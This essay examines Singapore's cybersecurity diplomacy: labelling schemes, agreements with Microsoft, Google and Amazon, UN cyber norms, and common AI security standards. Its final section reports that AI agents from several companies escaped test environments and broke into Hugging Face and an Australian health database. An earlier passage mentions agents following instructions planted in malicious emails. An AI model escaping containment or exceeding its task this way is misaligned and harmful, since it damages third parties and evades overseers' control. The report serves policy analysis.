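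Koh might have answered that security is a competitive advantage, so companies have their own reasons to invest in it. But customers can reward a secure company only if they can recognise one. Singapore already partly solves this problem for medical devices with a labelling scheme that has four levels of cybersecurity, with more thorough assessment at each higher level. A label for AI agents could work the same way without making security compulsory for everyone, though testers would struggle to keep up with systems that change with every update.

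Legal duties apply alongside the voluntary guidelines. Operators of critical information infrastructure have duties under the Cybersecurity Act, whether or not they use AI. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act also requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data, which would include the phone company's account records. A regulator could in principle use CSA's guidelines to judge what was reasonable, which would give the guidelines some force.

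Koh asked for more in his May 2026 letter to the owners of critical infrastructure. He wanted company boards, not just whoever runs the system, to answer for any serious risk they chose to accept.

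## International cooperation and common standards

Much of the AI that Singaporeans use comes from American companies, and many of the attacks on the country come from abroad, so guidance for local firms has a limited effect. When Koh talked about cooperation, he could mean an agreement with a technology company, talks between governments that distrust each other, or technical standards that several countries accept. He said much more in public about companies and governments than about standards.

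### Agreements with technology companies

At SICW 2023, Heng Swee Keat announced that CSA had separate memorandums of understanding with Microsoft and Google. CSA and the companies would share threat intelligence, run joint operations against cybercrime, train people and hold "exchanges on emerging and critical technologies, such as artificial intelligence", according to CSA's *CSA Collaborates with Microsoft and Google to Strengthen National Cyber Defence* (2023). The published terms provided for discussion of AI but did not commit either company to let CSA test its models or to report when one misbehaved.

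In CSA's version of Koh's "team effort" quotation, he adds that "Big Tech" plays a key role in shaping the digital terrain. Microsoft (2023) kept "Big Tech", but Google Cloud's *Google and CSA Partner to up the Ante* (2023) has "tech companies" instead. This trivial change suggests that press officers settled the text. A similar phrase, "team sport", comes not from Koh but from the title of a speech by Ong, one of his assistant chief executives, in *Cyber Public-Private Partnerships*.

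Google renewed its agreement at SICW 2025, with much more emphasis on AI. The new terms covered AI-driven intelligence sharing and joint work on AI-powered security tools (Frontier Enterprise, *Google, Singapore harness AI to bolster cyber defences*). Google, CSA and two other government agencies had also set up a sandbox, or controlled environment, to test AI agents for public services (Nurdianah Md Nur, *Singapore teams up with Google, AWS and TRM Labs*). Josephine Teo announced a similar agreement with Amazon's cloud business that week. Koh again called cybersecurity "a team effort" and said industry's expertise would help to "mitigate risks arising from the use of Cloud and Artificial Intelligence", according to Amazon (2025).

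CSA has good reasons to work with these companies. They see attacks on customers worldwide, and only Microsoft can fix a flaw in Microsoft's software. But they also sell both the systems CSA wants to secure and the products for securing them. Microsoft's 2023 announcement included training on "Microsoft solutions" and promoted Security Copilot, its new AI assistant for security staff. Google said it might help CSA develop policies on technologies such as AI. When it renewed the agreement in 2025, the government's technology agency was adopting one of its security products, Google Cloud Cybershield (Singapore Business Review's *Singapore, Google partner to enhance national cyber defences* (2025)).

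Companies are willing to share what they know about criminals, but they have less reason to disclose their own mistakes. Puthucheary (2024), in *Opening Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the AiSP AI Security Summit*, described one such mistake, in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, while trying to share a dataset.

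Signing with several rivals helps, since Google has reason to point out weaknesses in Microsoft's products, but not where they all want the same thing, such as light rules on AI. Koh does not address this conflict in his quotations about the agreements. A 2025 conference panel that included Google's Royal Hansen discussed the power of large technology companies, but Koh was not on it.

### Rival states in the same room

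Koh wanted China, Russia, the United States and the European Union in the same room because he expected "bigger trouble" when governments are not talking. "So, we provide a platform for people to speak," he told journalists on the last day of SICW 2025, according to Solano.

Josephine Teo gave the reasoning that same day, saying that governments that can't hear each other out have to make assumptions about each other, some of them wrong (Asia News Network's *Singapore pushes for dialogue among nations to avoid costly misunderstandings in cyberspace* (2025)). Koh made a similar point at GITEX Asia, a technology trade show, in April 2026. In *Cyber Stability*, Koh (2026) warned that in the "fog-of-the-internet" one misread signal could start a cycle of escalation. If a government finds foreign code in its power grid, the intruder may be spying, looking for something to steal or preparing sabotage.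 A government that wrongly assumes sabotage could retaliate for an attack that nobody had planned.

The public programme has less of this contact than "the same room" suggests. In 2024, the American, Russian and Chinese officials in the opening plenary spoke on separate panels. Singapore International Cyber Week's *2025 SICW Opening Ceremony and SICW Opening Plenary Session* (2025) lists a Chinese official and a Ukrainian deputy minister as keynote speakers on one panel, but no American or Russian official on any of the three panels. The useful conversations may well happen in private. Solano reports that many participants value the side meetings more than the official sessions, but outsiders can't judge what those meetings achieve.

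There seems to be no public record of what Koh said at the Summit dinners, the natural place to look for his views on diplomacy. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the keynote when Koh moderated in 2024. Teo (2025) confirmed in *Welcome Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore International Cyber Week* that the 2025 session with Michelle McGuinness was a fireside chat.

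Koh moderated a panel on the UN on 23 October 2025, with officials from Brazil, Fiji, Malaysia and Britain. Singapore International Cyber Week's *2025 High–Level Panels* (2025) gives only the organisers' question for the panel, which was how the UN could keep making progress when some people thought its cyber talks had not gone far enough.

### Voluntary norms and state-linked attacks

Those talks are based on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, which a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015. They include not damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, not attacking the teams that respond to cyber emergencies, and helping a country under attack when it asks. The norms are voluntary, so a state that ignores them faces no penalty.

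ASEAN's ministers subscribed in principle to the norms in 2018, at the meeting they hold during SICW. Teo said in 2025 that ASEAN was still the only region to have adopted them, and that the world as a whole had not. In 2015 the UN General Assembly had called on all states to be guided by them, so she was probably asking for a firmer commitment.

One objection to the norms is that they have not stopped the attacks. Koh said in his April 2026 speech that attacks on Singapore by advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that often work for states and stay hidden in a network for a long time, rose fourfold between 2021 and 2024. ASEAN's adoption of the norms could not have done much to prevent this, because a norm against attacking infrastructure protects a country only if the attacker follows it.

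Koh accepted that people might have "reasonable doubts as to whether international law and norms actually matter". He replied that "we have to keep on trying and not give up", because otherwise everyone would lose. This explains why Singapore wants rules, but not why an attacker would follow them. He made a better argument earlier in the speech, when he said that all countries would suffer without rules, "perhaps with the exception of the Great Powers". He also noted that officials now talk openly about "hack back", or retaliating against an attacker's systems. A small state would do badly if every victim decided for itself whom to retaliate against, and even a weak norm gives it grounds to complain.

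A complaint that a state has broken the norms has to name that state. Thian reports that Anne Neuberger, a White House official on the panel Koh moderated in 2023, wanted multilateral organisations to enforce the norms. Singapore has been more cautious. In 2025 it named UNC3886 as the group attacking its infrastructure, a step Koh called "unprecedented", but it did not name a country. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, has linked the group to China. Accusing China would make it harder to host Chinese officials every October, so Singapore's role as neutral ground probably limits what it can do to enforce the norms. The norms also barely cover espionage, which UNC3886 is known for.

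The UN has made some practical progress. In July 2025 a working group chaired by Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. Nakamitsu said at SICW that more than 115 states had joined a directory that tells officials whom to call in another government when something goes wrong. If misunderstanding is the danger, as Koh argued, the directory may help more than another statement of principle.

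States reached agreement on the final report partly by dropping earlier language that had reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The new forum will work by consensus, as DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, points out, so a few determined states can block a decision. Rules on AI would be at least as hard to agree on. Nakamitsu made AI one of the three subjects of her speech to the conference, but the eleven norms are older than generative AI and don't mention it.

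### Common standards for devices and for AI

Countries that disagree about how states should behave may still agree on how to build a secure product. In November 2023, a month after SICW, agencies from 18 countries, including CSA, signed the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the guidelines' development.

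The 2023 guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CSA's own 2024 guidelines follow the same order and add a stage for disposing of the system. The 2023 guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI systems. Under them, these companies should take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving it to the customers. For example, before a firm chooses another company's model for its chatbot, it should consider how someone might attack the chatbot. After release, it should monitor the chatbot's behaviour.

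The guidelines, which neither China nor Russia signed, are voluntary and set no pass mark, so a company can't get a certificate under them that another country would accept.

Singapore has got further with connected devices such as home cameras and routers. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for these devices has four levels, like the one for medical devices. The scheme led to a national standard and then to an international project, ISO/IEC 27404, which gives countries a common framework for such labels (Cybersecurity Magazine). Puthucheary, not Koh, presented this work at SICW 2023 and said it would help countries recognise each other's labels.

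Under an agreement with Britain, a smart camera with Singapore's label counts as compliant with Britain's product security law from 1 January 2026. A camera that meets the British law qualifies for a simplified application for the lowest level of Singapore's label, according to CSA's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025). Manufacturers avoid proving the same things twice, and each government keeps its own rules.

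CSA has since tried to extend this beyond bilateral deals. At SICW 2025 it issued a statement with agencies from ten other countries, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Britain, on common security requirements for devices. CSA's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025) does not list the United States or China as members, although China makes many of the devices.

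Countries would find it harder to accept each other's labels for AI. The British law, for example, bars devices from sharing an easily guessed default password, which an inspector can check. Whether an AI agent will follow instructions in a malicious email depends on its model, its own instructions and what its owner allows it to do, and any of these can change after the test. A country that accepted a foreign label for an AI agent would have to trust the other country's testers much more than it does for a camera.

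Koh does not seem to have called for common AI security standards in any publicly available remarks at SICW. Ministers came closer, with Heng speaking in 2023 about the importance of international standards bodies and Teo presenting the draft guidance on AI agents in 2025 as the start of a "global reference". Koh's closest remark that year, as paraphrased by Tech Edition, was about the importance of "inclusive global cooperation".

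He was more specific at CYBERUK, the British government's cybersecurity conference, in Glasgow. He said the aim was for countries to "harmonise and achieve a degree of coherence in our standards and frameworks", not to have identical standards. This would protect consumers and reduce companies' costs. The quotation comes from Populer's *CSA Delegation at CYBERUK 2023*, a repost of CSA's account with the wrong year in its headline. Conference Intel's *International Plenary* places the session that Koh chaired at CYBERUK 2026, although it misspells his name as "David Cole".

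Even in Glasgow, Koh discussed cybersecurity standards in general and did not call for common AI security standards. He also discussed AI-enabled threats, but his answer to them was strong cyber hygiene, meaning basic precautions such as installing updates.

### The request to AI companies in October 2026

By the next SICW, in October 2026, Koh had retired and AI companies had become a source of attacks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents trying to complete a task had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon admitted that their AI had also hacked other organisations. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a national health database in June.

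K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, announced at the conference on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had responded by asking the companies to tell governments about such incidents immediately. "We need to know something when it happens... in real time," he said (Chee, 2026, *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*). He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and attended a roundtable between several AI companies and officials from Australia, China, the United States and elsewhere. These meetings are good evidence for Koh's claim about who will come to Singapore.

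The UN norms would have been little help to Australia because they rely on governments to restrain themselves, and no government had ordered this attack. The agreements of 2023 and 2025 covered intelligence about attackers, but their published terms did not provide for an attack by a partner's own AI.

Shanmugam openly acknowledged that governments have little leverage. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He also defended limits on access to the most capable AI security tools, comparing the tools to powerful weapons. Governments that accept such limits may have to rely even more on what the companies tell them.

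Teo told Parliament on 6 October that Singapore's agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents. A day later, Tan Kiat How warned that organisations could not simply wait for others to tell them they were under attack. This matters because a company may not notice at once what its agent has done, and can't report it until it does.

Shanmugam said the companies had "expressed an attitude of cooperation", but he called the talks "a work in progress". Singapore already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents by law, but it was still asking the AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.
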